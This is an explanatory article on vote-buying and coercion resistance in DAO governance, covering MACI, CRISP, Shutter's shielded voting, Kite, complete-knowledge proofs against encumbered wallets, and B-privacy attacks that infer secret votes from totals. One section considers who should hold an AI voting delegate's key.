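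Suppose again that Maria wants to vote no and Victor offers her $20 to vote yes. To register Maria, her computer creates a voting key, separate from the one that controls her wallet, and sends the public half to the MACI contract. A second contract, the gatekeeper, decides who may register, for example by requiring a certain token or proof of identity. Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), which develops MACI, describes a plugin for DAOs that sets each member's voting power by the tokens they held when the proposal appeared.

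Maria's computer then encrypts her vote so that only she and the coordinator can read it. The computer creates a one-time key pair and combines the private key with the coordinator's public key to produce a secret number, which it uses to encrypt the vote. The coordinator computes the same number from its own private key and Maria's one-time public key, and uses it to decrypt the vote.

Charbonnet's *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* explains that the message contains the voter's choice, its weight and the voting key she wants to use from then on, which can be her current key or a new one. She signs the message with her current voting key and can send it from any account.

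The contract keeps a running fingerprint of all the messages. Each new fingerprint depends on the one before, so leaving out or altering a single message would change the final value. After the poll closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages and checks each signature against the voter's current key. Maria could send these two:

| Order sent | Maria's message | Signed with | What the coordinator does |
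|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vote no, and replace key 1 with key 2 | Key 1 | Counts the no and records key 2 |
| Second | Vote yes | Key 1 | Rejects it, because her key is now key 2 |

She shows Victor the second message, collects $20, and her no counts.

The coordinator must also prove that it followed the rules, using a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that a contract can check. The proof shows that the coordinator knows a set of votes that encrypt to exactly the messages on the blockchain, and that the valid votes among them add up to the published result. Anyone can verify this without learning how anyone voted. The coordinator processes the messages in batches to keep each proof small enough for the blockchain.

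### Why Victor can't tell

Maria can prove what the second message says by giving Victor her one-time key. He decrypts the message and finds a yes with a valid signature from the key she registered. But she can't prove she didn't send the first message. If 300 encrypted messages came before the one she showed him, any of them could be hers, and she can't open the ones other people sent. The coordinator's proof covers all the messages together and doesn't reveal which ones the coordinator rejected.

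Victor could ask for the voting key instead. If Maria has already replaced it, he gets a key that no longer works, with no indication that she has replaced it.

The argument holds only if a voter's messages are hidden among other people's. A reply in the forum thread *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* points out that the first person to vote can vote yes and then replace her key with one that nobody holds. Victor knows that no earlier message cancelled her vote and that no later one can change it, so she has a receipt.

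### Which message counts first

The system in the table processes messages in the order they arrive, which gives Victor another way to buy Maria's vote if he reaches her early enough. He can pay her to replace her key with one he controls as soon as she registers. *MACI v3 Design proposal*, a document from MACI's developers, notes that a briber could write a contract that registers her and changes the key in a single transaction. She would then have no chance to trick him.

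The developers responded by processing messages in reverse order. In an example from PSE's *MACI Key Change*, Maria registers key 1 and, on Victor's orders, sends a message replacing it with his key 2. He votes yes with key 2. Maria then votes no with key 1. The coordinator reads her no first, when key 1 is still valid, so it counts. Victor's yes fails because the coordinator hasn't yet reached the message that would make key 2 valid.

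Under this order, the trick in the table would fail because the coordinator would read the yes vote before the key change. Maria instead has to show Victor her yes vote and then send a later message that votes no and replaces her key, which voids everything she sent before. Victor still can't tell whether she sent it. But the forum reply's objection now applies to the end of the poll, because if the last message votes yes and replaces the sender's key with one that nobody holds, Victor can be sure it counted.

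If Victor has a copy of Maria's key, they race to send the last message. *MACI v3 Design proposal* warns that the briber may win because he probably has more money for transaction fees. It recommends abandoning key changes and going back to processing messages in order of arrival, with each voter numbering her messages. A briber with a copy of the key would then have to guess how many messages she had already sent.

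It isn't clear how much key changes still matter in practice. *MACI research problems*, by the MACI developer ctrlc03 (2025), says that reverse processing leaves them barely implemented, except as a way to cancel earlier votes. But PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a comparison of twelve systems from November 2025, attributes version 3's resistance to bribery to them. Either way, Victor is in doubt because Maria can cancel a vote she has shown him.

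### What could still go wrong

The coordinator can read every vote, see the running total and follow key changes, so a corrupt coordinator could tell Victor whether Maria's yes vote counted. Victor would then have the evidence that MACI is meant to deny him, and he would need to bribe only one party to get it. The coordinator can also refuse to publish a result it dislikes, or lose its key and be unable to publish one. According to PSE, it can't invent votes, leave out valid ones or extend the deadline, because its proof would fail.

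Newer versions let voters register once and then join each poll with a fresh key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the voter owns one of the registered keys without revealing which. If enough other people have registered, even the coordinator may not know who cast a vote. This protects Maria's privacy, but a corrupt coordinator could still help her sell her vote. She could tell Victor which key was hers, and the coordinator could confirm that the vote from that key counted.

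Maria must also control the key she registers. *A vote-buying attack prevention tactic in MACI* describes a briber who creates a key pair and pays a voter to register the public key. Only he has the private key, so she can't cancel anything. The paper suggests adding a period between registration and voting when she can ask the coordinator to change the key.

Buterin's original design discouraged key selling with a deposit. Anyone who could sign with Maria's key could take her deposit and have her account removed, so she would hesitate to give the key to a stranger. The deposit doesn't help if she creates the key in trusted hardware, like the dark DAO's encumbered wallets, because the hardware can let Victor vote without letting him take the deposit. MACI's documentation argues that locking up a later key is less useful to him, since he can't know whether she has already replaced it. A DAO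 would therefore need to check each key at registration.

Using a new key for each poll makes votes easier to sell, because Maria can sell that key and keep her main secret key for the next vote. *MACI v3 Design proposal* suggests calculating each poll key by adding the poll's public number to her main key. Anyone who bought the poll key could subtract that number to get the main key, so selling one vote would also mean giving up control of all her future votes.

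MACI also depends on the gatekeeper's rules. If a poll gives each person one vote, someone who passes the identity check under 50 names gets 50 votes, and MACI will count them all. Tokens avoid that problem, but others can see when members register from their usual wallets, so Victor could pay Maria not to register and check that she didn't.

Finally, Victor can pay for the result instead of individual votes. *MACI and group bribe attacks* argues that MACI doesn't prevent this but makes it far more expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 holders who would each lose $500, Victor could buy every visible vote for a little over 5 cents each, or about $500 in total.

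With MACI, he can only promise to pay people if the proposal passes. Maria would then be paid even if she voted no, so the promise affects her choice only when her vote decides the result. In that case she would lose $500 by voting yes, so he has to promise her more than that. Promising that much to all 10,000 holders would cost over $5 million. By Dal Bó's reasoning, he would need to promise it only to a bare majority, but that would still cost about $2.5 million, or 5,000 times the price of buying visible votes.

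### Small rounds and high costs

People have mostly used MACI to distribute grants. clr.fund lets the Ethereum community divide donations among projects, and it had completed seven rounds with MACI when version 1.0 was released. The seventh had drawn just over $6,000, and an eighth had passed $20,000. Visitors to the ETHDam hackathon later used MACI to divide $10,000 among projects, according to PSE. Some rounds on Gitcoin, a larger grants platform, have also used it.

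These sums are tiny compared with the treasuries of large DAOs, so they are weak evidence of how well MACI would resist a determined briber. They were also more often at stake in grant votes, where voters spread support over many projects, than in the yes-or-no decisions that DAOs make about their software.

PSE considers submitting votes through MACI too expensive on Ethereum itself but affordable on the cheaper networks built on top of it. It says submitting 89 votes takes about 2.8 million gas (Ethereum's unit of computing work), or roughly 31,000 per vote. Setting up MACI is also complicated, and PSE hasn't seen strong demand for secret voting from DAOs.

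Development of MACI may have slowed. PSE's comparison lists no live deployment of version 3, and *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting* reports that MACI's code repository was archived on 19 August 2026. Archived repositories are usually read-only. Anyone can still use the code, but a DAO that adopted it might have to maintain it itself.

### Replacing the single coordinator

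*MACI v3 Design proposal* proposes splitting the coordinator's private key among several "guardians", who might be rival parties in an election. Each guardian's members would hold parts of its share, so that a few absences wouldn't block the count. All the guardians would hand over their shares once voting closed. The coordinator couldn't read any votes before then unless every guardian helped.

Splitting the key this way protects the running total better than it protects against bribery. According to the proposal, the coordinator would get the key too late to collude with bribers. But Victor could wait to pay the $20 until the coordinator had read the votes, just as a buyer at Arbitrum could wait for encrypted votes to become public.

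Giving each of several coordinators full powers has a different drawback. As ctrlc03 points out, one coordinator could finish the count if the others disappeared, but any of them could also leak the votes.

A stronger approach is never to decrypt individual votes. CRISP, a voting protocol from the Enclave project, uses homomorphic encryption, which lets computers add up encrypted votes without reading them. Each member of a committee holds part of the decryption key, and enough members must cooperate to decrypt the total.

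Encryption alone would leave Maria with a receipt, because she could give Victor the random number she used. CRISP prevents this by letting anyone "mask" her vote, which means adding an encrypted zero to it. The vote stays the same, but the encrypted text changes completely and no longer matches her number. Masking also looks the same as a new vote from Maria, so Victor can't tell whether she has changed her vote. The method works only if enough other people or computers mask votes.

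If enough committee members colluded, they could still decrypt individual votes, possibly without leaving a trace. PSE suggests "snitching" schemes, in which members would lose their deposits if there were evidence of collusion. In November 2025 CRISP was running only on test networks, with a full launch planned for early 2026.

AMBCrypto reports that Buterin endorsed Interfold as a realisation of ideas behind MACI because no single operator controls the process. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*, he also sees obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing its results, as a possible route to collusion-resistant voting without even a trusted committee, though this remains a research goal.

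### Shielded voting and Kite

Most DAOs that hide votes use a simpler system, Shutter's "shielded voting", which Snapshot has offered since 2022. PSE puts its use at more than 850 DAOs, 5,500 proposals and 350,000 encrypted votes, in a comparison of voting systems written with Shutter. Each group helped to assess its own system, but no other system in the comparison is used nearly as much by DAOs.

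In shielded voting, a committee of "Keypers" creates an encryption key for each proposal, and members' computers use it to encrypt their choices. When voting closes, enough Keypers combine their shares of the decryption key to decrypt the votes, and Snapshot publishes them all. This stops members from following whichever option is ahead or timing their votes to the running total. But a briber can still wait until voting closes, check the published votes and then pay. Kleros, the online court, was testing shielded voting for jurors in 2025.

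Shutter has also built a prototype of permanent shielded voting, which adds up the encrypted votes and decrypts only the total. Victor could no longer look up Maria's vote, but she could still prove it to him by keeping the random number used to encrypt it and showing him that number. PSE therefore rates this version as private but not resistant to coercion. Its privacy is also limited in token-weighted votes, where *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) found that the totals alone can expose some voters.

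Kite instead hides which delegate a voter chooses. Maria chooses a delegate from a group, and the public record shows only that she has delegated to someone in it. Even the delegate doesn't learn that she chose them. This would protect her from a powerful delegate who might punish her for leaving. She can move her votes at any time, but the change doesn't affect a vote that has already begun.

Kite is still a prototype. Its tests used groups of only 5 to 20 delegates, and hiding a choice among more delegates takes more computation. Creating the necessary proof can take minutes on an ordinary laptop. Maria can also prove whom she chose by revealing the secret numbers she used, so a service like LobbyFi could still pay people to delegate to it.

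| System | What it hides | From whom | For how long | Can Maria prove her choice to Victor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACI | Each vote | Everyone except the coordinator | Permanently, if the coordinator stays silent | Not normally, unless the coordinator helps |
| CRISP | Each vote | Everyone, unless enough committee members collude | Permanently | No, if others mask enough votes |
| Shielded voting | Each vote and the running total | Everyone, unless enough Keypers collude | Until voting closes | Yes, once the votes are public |
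| Permanent shielded voting | Each vote | Everyone, unless enough Keypers collude | Permanently | Yes, with the random number |
| Kite | Who delegated to whom, and optionally the delegate's vote | The public and the delegate | Permanently | Yes, she can prove whom she chose |

### Who should hold an AI delegate's key?

MACI has no feature for delegation, so an owner who wants an AI agent to vote for her has to either give it a voting key or approve each vote herself, and whether MACI protects her depends on which she chooses.

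If the operator creates and registers the key, as Event Horizon does with its agents' wallets, the owner can't cancel a vote. Victor could pay Maria to tell her agent to vote yes, and she couldn't take his money and secretly vote no unless the agent let her change her instructions unseen. If she could also prove what the agent was running, its vote would become a receipt like those auditable agents can provide.

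Maria could instead create the key herself and give the agent a copy, but MACI would treat both holders alike, because anyone with the key can sign a vote or replace the key. If the coordinator processes messages in order of arrival, a dishonest operator could replace the key so that Maria's copy no longer works. If it processes them in reverse, the operator could wait until the last minute and overwrite her vote.

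Maria would be safest if the agent drafted each vote and she signed it with a key that only she has. She could still deceive Victor, and the operator couldn't sell her vote without fooling her first. But she would have to take part in every vote, which is what she hired the agent to avoid. A better arrangement might give the agent a key that can only vote and let Maria keep the right to replace that key. She could then cancel the agent's votes when she wanted and ignore the rest. MACI would need a new kind of permission for this.

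BeTrueCore, a rival project, would avoid the problem by leaving AI out. In its post *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, BeTrueCore agrees with Buterin that turnout is low and that voters face social pressure, but argues that people should cast their own votes in secret. Secrecy could ease the pressure, but it wouldn't give members more time to read proposals.

### When the operator sells the votes

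Suppose an operator holds the keys for 600 of a DAO's 1,000 equal votes, and Victor offers to buy all 600. MACI gives Victor some reason to hesitate, because the operator could show him 600 yes votes, take his money and then cancel them all.

But a bloc this large is hard to hide in the total. If all 1,000 members vote and yes receives 450, Victor knows that the operator held back at least 150 of its 600 votes. If the operator delivers none, yes can't receive more than 400 and must lose. Victor can therefore make the payment conditional on yes receiving at least 600 votes. Even if the other 400 members all voted yes, the operator would have to deliver 200 votes to be paid, and it would have to deliver more if any of them voted no. An operator that hopes to sell votes again also has a reason to deliver what it promised.

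MACI makes it harder for Victor to verify what he bought, but it leaves the owners worse off than public voting would, because it removes their easiest way to catch a dishonest operator. Each owner would see only the total and might never learn that the operator had sold her vote. Even if 300 owners had asked for a no, they could tell that the operator had ignored some of them only if the no side received fewer than 300 votes.

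### Secret ballots and accountable delegates

Human delegates create the same conflict. PSE warns that a delegate who votes in secret could publicly endorse one option and vote for another. An AI delegate could also publish a careful argument for voting no while its operator signed a yes vote. The people it represents couldn't judge its voting record, so they would have little basis for moving their votes to another delegate.

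Some members also want public votes for other reasons. A member who doesn't understand a technical proposal may look at how a developer she trusts has voted. Public counts can also warn a DAO about an attack, as when Compound's members campaigned against the hostile proposal of July 2024. PSE thinks this benefit is too small to outweigh the case for secrecy. The Compound vote partly supports this view, since most of the votes in favour came too late to give opponents much warning.

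PSE suggests a compromise in which members delegate in secret but delegates must vote in public, as elected representatives usually do. This would keep delegates accountable, but Victor could check that a delegate he had bribed voted as agreed. If a few delegates hold most of a DAO's votes, he will most want to bribe them, so the compromise would mainly protect the votes he needs least. It would help more where voting power is widely spread.

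PSE also notes that no system in its comparison lets delegates disclose their votes only to the people they represent. If one did, Victor could see the votes by joining that group, as with proofs of an agent's instructions.

A personal agent avoids much of the conflict because only its owner needs to see its votes. An agent that votes for hundreds of people probably has to vote in public, so the DAO would need other protections against bribery.

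Voting rules could require the delegate to vote publicly a few days before the close and let members secretly overrule it. Victor could see that the delegate had voted yes, but he wouldn't know how many of its votes would still count. Members' personal agents could watch for votes that conflicted with their owners' wishes, so the owners wouldn't have to follow every proposal. Snapshot already lets members overrule a delegate, but it doesn't keep their votes secret permanently. PSE found no on-chain system for secret voting that lets members change their delegate during a vote.

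## Complete-knowledge proofs: checking that a voter controls her own key

MACI helps Maria only if she can secretly cancel the vote she showed Victor. Other coercion-resistant systems also rely on her deceiving him, typically with a fake vote that the system later replaces or ignores, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting. An encumbered wallet takes away her freedom to do this, because it keeps her key in a TEE and signs only what its rules allow. A complete-knowledge proof would let a DAO check that a voter has unrestricted access to her key before accepting her votes.

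### How encumbrance defeats coercion resistance

Austgen and colleagues claim in *Liquefaction* that dark DAOs effectively break all coercion-resistant designs, including MACI and Civitas. Civitas is based on the scheme of Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, in which Maria can give Victor a fake credential. It replaces that scheme's single trusted registrar with a group of registrars, some of whom may be dishonest.

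Suppose Maria instead registers through a wallet that runs in a TEE. The wallet deals with the registrars for her and receives the real credential, which she never sees. It then votes yes, as Victor ordered, and Civitas counts the vote because the credential is real. Maria can still invent fake credentials, but they won't help her vote no.

*TEEvil* (2019) describes a similar attack, in which a program in a TEE leases a person's identity. To the voting service, the program is both the voter and the device she votes with. Voter privacy makes it very hard for the authorities to tell this program from an honest voting device. If the program has valid credentials, it can also check that the vote went through, using the same tools honest voters use.

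The attack depends on whether Victor reaches Maria before she registers. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) found Civitas coercion-resistant in three settings. In one of them, the coercer can demand the voter's private key and give her any orders, but only after she has registered properly. An encumbered wallet breaks that condition by taking over the registration. But if Maria has already registered on her own computer, she can load a fake credential into Victor's wallet and keep the real one.

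The claim therefore holds for Civitas if the wallet is in place at registration. An election office could prevent that by making people register in a supervised room without their own devices. DAO members create their keys at home, so a DAO can't easily do the same.

A voting system may not be able to avoid this problem by giving voters no secrets to lock up. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) proves that several kinds of protocol can't be fully coercion-resistant if the voter and the voting server share no secret beforehand. Without one, a coercer can use public information to reconstruct everything the voter starts with, then send the server any signal she could have sent. A voter using one of these protocols therefore needs a secret to escape last-minute coercion, but an encumbered wallet can keep that secret from her.

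### Why an ordinary proof isn't enough

A DAO could ask Maria to sign a random message, but an encumbered wallet could do that for her, since the message isn't a vote. Cryptographic proofs of knowledge, which show that someone "knows" a secret without revealing it, have the same weakness, as D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) explain in *SPoCK*. The secret may sit in a TEE that allows only limited access, or several computers may each hold a share of it and produce the proof together, a technique called multiparty computation.

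A common type of proof shows what goes wrong. Maria's private key is a number, *x*. She picks a random number, *r*, and publishes a commitment, which fixes *r* without revealing it. The verifier sends her a number, *c*, as a question, and she answers with

*s* = *r* + *c* × *x*

The verifier can check *s* against her commitment and her public key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, but small numbers are enough to show the idea. If *x* is 7 and *r* is 5, the answer to question 2 is 19. Someone who doesn't know *r* learns nothing about *x* from that answer. But if Maria also answers question 3 with the same *r*, she gives 26, and anyone can subtract 19 from 26 to get her key, 7.

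The usual argument that the prover knows *x* relies on this subtraction. In theory, one could stop the prover after the commitment, ask one question, rewind to the same point and ask another. The two answers would reveal the key, so the prover must already know it. But the prover may be Maria and a TEE working together. The TEE can answer only one question for each *r*, and Maria can't rewind it. She can then pass the test without being able to extract her own key.

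*Complete Knowledge* (2023) proposed a stricter standard. The prover must show, without revealing her key to the verifier, that she can use it without restriction. For example, she must be able to write it down or sign any message with it. Mahimna Kelkar, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on both dark DAO projects.

Buterin had suggested checking this in person when he proposed MACI in 2019. Maria would split her key into two random numbers that add up to it and put each in a separate envelope. She would also publish a corresponding number for each part, so the verifier could check that the parts combine to match her public key. The verifier would then open one envelope of his choice and check its contents against the published number. One part alone reveals nothing about the key. If Maria could fill only one envelope correctly, she would have a one-in-two chance of getting caught. After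 ten rounds with new numbers, her chance of escaping would be below one in 1,000. This could work for a club that meets in person, but DAO members are often strangers in different countries.

### Proofs with a TEE or a mining machine

*Complete Knowledge* offers two ways to do the check remotely. In one, a program in a TEE gives Maria her key in readable form instead of locking it up, so she can copy it. An attestation shows that this program ran. This takes little computing, but the DAO has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

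The other construction uses Bitcoin mining machines. Their specialised chips compute hashes, short fingerprints of data, far faster than ordinary processors. The chips have no protected memory, so whoever runs a machine can read the data going into it.

Maria fixes one *r* and calculates her answers to a huge number of questions. The machine hashes the answers one by one until a hash begins with enough zeros, and she sends the verifier only the answer that produced it. The verifier can check that answer quickly but can't work out her key from it. But the machine has received many answers based on the same *r*, and any two reveal the key. The full method repeats this with several values of *r*. It builds on a technique by Marc Fischlin that makes the key recoverable from a single run, without rewinding.

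A TEE could keep the answers secret by doing the hashing itself, but it would be too slow. According to D'Antona and colleagues, the proof assumes that a cheater can hide only a fraction of the hashes, and that the inputs to the others are enough to recover the key.

If, for example, the hash must begin with 49 binary zeros, finding one takes about 560 trillion attempts on average. A mining machine that computes 10 trillion hashes a second needs about a minute. An ordinary computer that computes 10 million a second needs nearly two years, and a TEE on the same computer would be no faster. Victor would need about a million such computers to match the mining machine. The DAO would also have to set a deadline and include something unpredictable in the task, so that he couldn't start months earlier.

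Ciszewski, Dziembowski and Lizurej (2025) demonstrated practical attacks on the original mining construction and on an earlier scheme by Miller and colleagues. Bitcoin's hash function processes long messages in pieces, so someone can compute the early steps in advance. A TEE could process the secret part itself and send the mining machine only an intermediate result. The machine would then do most of the computation without receiving Maria's answers. Ciszewski and colleagues propose modified versions that avoid this weakness, and a DAO should use one of those.

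D'Antona and colleagues' SPoCK ("sequential proofs of complete knowledge") could make mining machines unnecessary. It forces the prover to compute hashes in sequence, so extra machines don't speed up the work much. This needs far fewer hashes and is especially effective against computers that split a key between them, because they have to keep exchanging messages. If each step took them 10 milliseconds, a million steps would take nearly three hours, whereas one ordinary computer with the whole key could finish in under a second.

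A TEE doesn't have that delay, because it does all the work on one processor. D'Antona and colleagues therefore propose a variant that also needs a lot of memory throughout, which improves security against TEEs. This variant may help less against newer server TEEs, which can protect an entire virtual machine with plenty of memory.

These methods are still mostly at the research stage. Kelkar and his co-authors built a prototype whose proofs a smart contract can check. Austgen and colleagues report that Flashbots planned a "CK ceremony", where CK stands for complete knowledge. It isn't clear whether the ceremony took place, and no large DAO appears to require such proofs.

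### What a passed check tells a DAO

The DAO should check Maria's key when she registers it. If she later moves the key into an encumbered wallet, Victor can't be sure that she hasn't kept a copy. One proof can therefore protect a key for as long as she uses it, but a replacement key needs its own proof. In MACI, key changes have to stay secret, so the coordinator might have to verify the new proof without revealing that anyone had submitted it.

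Passing the check doesn't show that the person with the key is Maria. If Victor creates the key and pays her to register it, as in the attack on MACI, he can complete the proof himself without cheating. A proof made at home can't rule this out, and neither would Buterin's envelopes if Victor filled them for her.

Even so, the check makes selling riskier when the same key controls her votes and her money. With an encumbered wallet, she can sell one vote and keep everything else, but if she gives Victor the key itself, he can take all her tokens. She risks much less with MACI because it uses a separate voting key, unless MACI requires a deposit, as in Buterin's original design.

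The check is also useful only if the voting system gives Maria a way to deceive Victor:

| Voting system | If her key may be encumbered | If she has complete knowledge of her key |
|---|---|---|
| Votes are or become public | Victor can control her vote or pay after seeing it | Victor can still pay after seeing it |
| Votes stay secret and she can replace them | Victor can control her vote through the wallet | She can take his money and secretly vote no |

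LobbyFi could have passed the check with its own keys and still sold the same 19.3 million votes at Arbitrum. A delegate who agreed to a $10,000 bribe in a private message could also have passed. Victor can verify either purchase from the public record. Complete-knowledge proofs therefore can't replace secret ballots, but they remove one way of getting around secret ballots.

### The cost to honest voters

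Few token holders own a mining machine. Maria could pay a company to run one for her, but its staff could work out her key from her answers, which is the same feature that makes the proof convincing. She might have to buy or borrow a machine and run it herself, unless SPoCK proves practical on ordinary computers.

The check would also inconvenience people who protect their keys well. Some wallets keep a key inside a secure chip, while others divide it among several devices so that a thief can't steal it from any one of them. To pass the check, their owners might have to put the whole key on an ordinary computer, which would expose it to theft. Tokens controlled by a smart contract may have no single private key to test.

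Requiring a difficult proof before voting could help bribers, because some members would stop voting and turnout would fall further. A DAO could limit the drop by checking only large holders and delegates, but large holders could avoid the check by splitting their tokens among small accounts.

A TEE-based proof would be easier for voters, but it relies on the same kind of hardware as a dark DAO. The physical attacks on Intel and AMD chips make encumbrance less reliable, but they can also help Victor defeat the check. He could extract the attestation key from a TEE in his own laboratory and forge a statement that Maria had seen her private key, while her real key stayed in a different, intact TEE. He can break any machine that the DAO trusts, but Maria would have to break the particular one that holds her key.

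*After Wiretap and Battering RAM*, a talk by the security company Trail of Bits, suggests designs with several layers of protection. A DAO could require both a TEE-based proof and a mining proof so that Victor would have to defeat both, although honest voters would also have to complete both.

### Why a well-protected AI delegate would fail

An AI delegate such as NEAR's planned shade agent may keep its key in a TEE so that its operator can't use the key to sell votes. But the key would then fail a complete-knowledge check because nobody has unrestricted access to it, which is also why the check rejects a dark DAO's wallet.

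An agent whose operator keeps the key in an ordinary file would pass, so the check would favour the agent that is easier for a dishonest employee to misuse. Giving the key to the agent's software instead of the operator doesn't help. If the software runs on an ordinary server, whoever controls the server can read its memory, and if it runs in a TEE, the key is encumbered again.

No published design appears to resolve this conflict for voting agents. The approaches below are inferences from how the existing tools work.

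A DAO could test only the owner's key and let her agent vote with a separate key until she withdraws permission, much like the arrangement that would suit MACI. Maria would prove complete knowledge of her own key when she registers, and the agent could keep its key in a TEE. If Victor paid her to tell the agent to vote yes, she could take his money and then vote no with her own key.

This works only if she can overrule the agent secretly. If withdrawals were public, Victor would check that she hadn't made one before paying her. The system must also refuse any permission she can't withdraw, because Victor would ask for one. Her own vote would have to take priority even if the agent voted last.

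It would also leave a busy owner exposed. If Victor bribed the operator to change the agent's instructions, Maria's right to overrule its vote would help only if she noticed.

Alternatively, a DAO could accept a TEE-held key if an attestation showed that an approved program held it. The program would have to let Maria change her instructions in secret and never lock them for a buyer. But Maria needs an account or password to control the program, and Victor could encumber that instead. The DAO would still have to check that she controls this access herself, and review every update to the agent's code.

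*CrudiTEE* (2024), a paper on wallets rather than voting, describes a service that keeps customers' keys in TEEs and makes the company running it put down collateral. The company loses that money if someone uses a key without the owner's permission, or if it refuses a legitimate request. When a customer disputes a signature, the company must show within a set period that she authorised it. If it can't, a smart contract compensates her automatically.

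An operator of voting agents could make the same promise, but the collateral would have to be large enough to discourage a sale. A $10,000 deposit wouldn't protect a vote on a $200,000 grant if Victor offered the operator $50,000. Victor could also use the operator's proof that Maria approved a yes vote as a receipt, just as he could use an attestation of her agent's instructions.

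## B-privacy: what published totals give away about secret votes

Suppose a DAO has adopted both defences. Maria can secretly replace her vote, and she has proved that nobody has locked up her key. She takes Victor's $20 and votes no. When the DAO publishes the result, Victor may be able to tell from the totals alone that she cheated him.

Published totals rarely reveal individual votes when everyone has one vote. If 450 people vote yes and 550 vote no, the count doesn't show how any particular person voted. But token holdings are seldom equal, and an unusual holding can reveal how its owner voted. In the simplest example from Breckenridge and colleagues, Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly 1. If the totals are 1,507 for yes and 2,510.2 for no, Alice voted no.

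New systems for secret voting in DAOs publish totals of this kind. Aragon, which makes software for running DAOs, describes a plugin in *Introducing Confidential Voting with Zama* that keeps each vote permanently encrypted but decrypts the exact totals for yes, no and abstain. Aragon also offers a test version of CRISP that publishes the final tally. Aragon says its plugin resists coercion because voters can replace their votes, as in MACI, but the totals could still expose each voter's final vote. *Privocracy* (2026), another design for weighted voting, openly allows for this, promising that an attacker learns nothing about a vote except what the total reveals.

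### Working backwards from the totals

Three voters hold 3.5, 2 and 1 tokens, and the published result is 4.5 for yes and 2 for no. Victor knows who voted and how many tokens each of them has, as he usually would in a DAO. The eight possible combinations of votes give yes totals of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. These are all different, so 4.5 can only come from 3.5 + 1, and Victor knows that the holders of 3.5 and 1 voted yes and the holder of 2 voted no.

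He can also work out the votes without listing the combinations. The holder of 3.5 can't have voted no, because the whole no side has only 2. Taking her tokens out of the yes total leaves 1 for yes and 2 for no. The holder of 2 has too many tokens to fit in the remaining yes total, so he voted no, and the last voter must have voted yes. Breckenridge and colleagues call this the whale attack. It takes very little computing, so it works however many people vote, as long as some of them hold enough tokens.

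If no voter is that large, Victor can use a subset-sum attack, which looks for a group of voters whose tokens add up to the published total. Token balances typically have 18 decimal places, so two different groups almost never have the same total, and a group that matches is almost certainly the right one.

The search is difficult because 44 voters can form about 17.6 trillion groups. The researchers use a well-known shortcut, which splits the voters into two sets of 22, lists the 4.2 million possible sums for each set, and looks for a pair that gives the right total. This is practical for up to about 45 voters. The whale attack also helps, because each large voter it identifies leaves one fewer to search.

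### Recovering real votes

Nearly all DAO votes are public, so the researchers could treat them as secret, try to recover them, and check the results against the actual votes. They used 3,844 Snapshot proposals from 31 DAOs, dating from September 2020 to February 2025.

The two attacks together identified at least one person's vote with certainty on 81.0% of the proposals and every vote on 29.2%. On the proposals where they identified any votes, they recovered 41.6% of the ballots on average, but those ballots carried 85.1% of the voting weight.

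The attacks recovered every vote on 791 of the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters. They fell short on the other 87 only because some people with identical holdings had voted differently, and the totals did not reveal which of them had cast which vote.

Having more voters doesn't always make votes more private. Arbitrum's votes drew about ten times as many people as those of Aavegotchi, a blockchain game, but its voting power is much more concentrated. On proposals that passed or failed by a margin of more than 90%, the whale attack exposed 88.0% of the voting weight at Arbitrum and 38.1% at Aavegotchi. Most DAO votes are lopsided, and individual votes are easiest to infer from lopsided results, because almost any large voter has more tokens than the whole losing side and so must have voted with the winners.

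### Putting a price on what the DAO publishes

Victor can bribe Maria without being certain how she voted. He can pay her whenever the published result makes it likelier that she obeyed, and offer her more to make up for the times he gets it wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore measure privacy in money. B-privacy is the smallest total bribe that gets the briber the outcome he wants with a given probability, such as 90%, when he can base payment only on what the DAO publishes.

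They calculate it with a game that has three steps:

1. Victor, who wants yes to win, promises each voter an amount and states which published results will trigger the payment.
2. Everyone votes at the same time. Each voter knows her own preference but has only a rough idea of other people's, and she chooses whatever leaves her better off on average.
3. The DAO publishes the result, and Victor pays as promised.

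In the game, voters have no other way to prove their votes to Victor, so it measures the risk that remains when a system like MACI works as intended.

Maria's choice depends on two probabilities. Her pivotality, *Δ*, is how much her voting no instead of yes raises the chance that no wins. Her bribe margin, *α*, is how much her voting yes instead of no raises the chance that Victor pays her. She votes yes if

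*α* × bribe ≥ *Δ* × what she loses if yes wins

Suppose she would lose $500 and her pivotality is 1%. Voting yes then costs her $5 on average, and the bribe she needs depends on how well Victor can check on her:

| What the DAO publishes | Bribe margin | Smallest bribe she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 100% | $5 |
| Totals that give Victor a weak clue | 25% | $20 |
| Only the winner | 1% | $500 |

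If the DAO announces only the winner, Victor's best option is the group bribe that is still possible under MACI, a promise to pay if yes wins. Maria's bribe margin then equals her pivotality, so the two cancel out and he has to offer her the full $500.

The bribe margin also reflects voters' privacy. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a voter's average plausible deniability, or how far the result leaves open that she voted the other way, is exactly 1 − *α*. In the middle row of the table, Maria keeps three-quarters of her deniability.

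B-privacy covers only schemes in which Victor promises each voter a single amount, so it isn't a minimum for two-part offers such as the pivotal bribe, which promised a cent, plus $20 if the vote proved decisive. It also measures the money he has to promise, which can be far more than he pays.

### Adding noise to the totals

Publishing only the winner gives the most protection, but members would no longer know whether a proposal had passed by a wide margin or by a few tokens. Breckenridge and colleagues consider that information essential for trust in the result. They propose adding random error, or noise, to the published totals.

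The error comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, so small errors are much more common than large ones. In the main tests, the researchers set its scale so that 95% of the time the error is no more than 10% of all votes cast, and half of the time it is below 2.3%.

In the example with three voters, the DAO might move 0.3 from yes to no and publish 4.2 for yes and 2.3 for no. No group of holdings adds up to 4.2, so the subset-sum attack fails.

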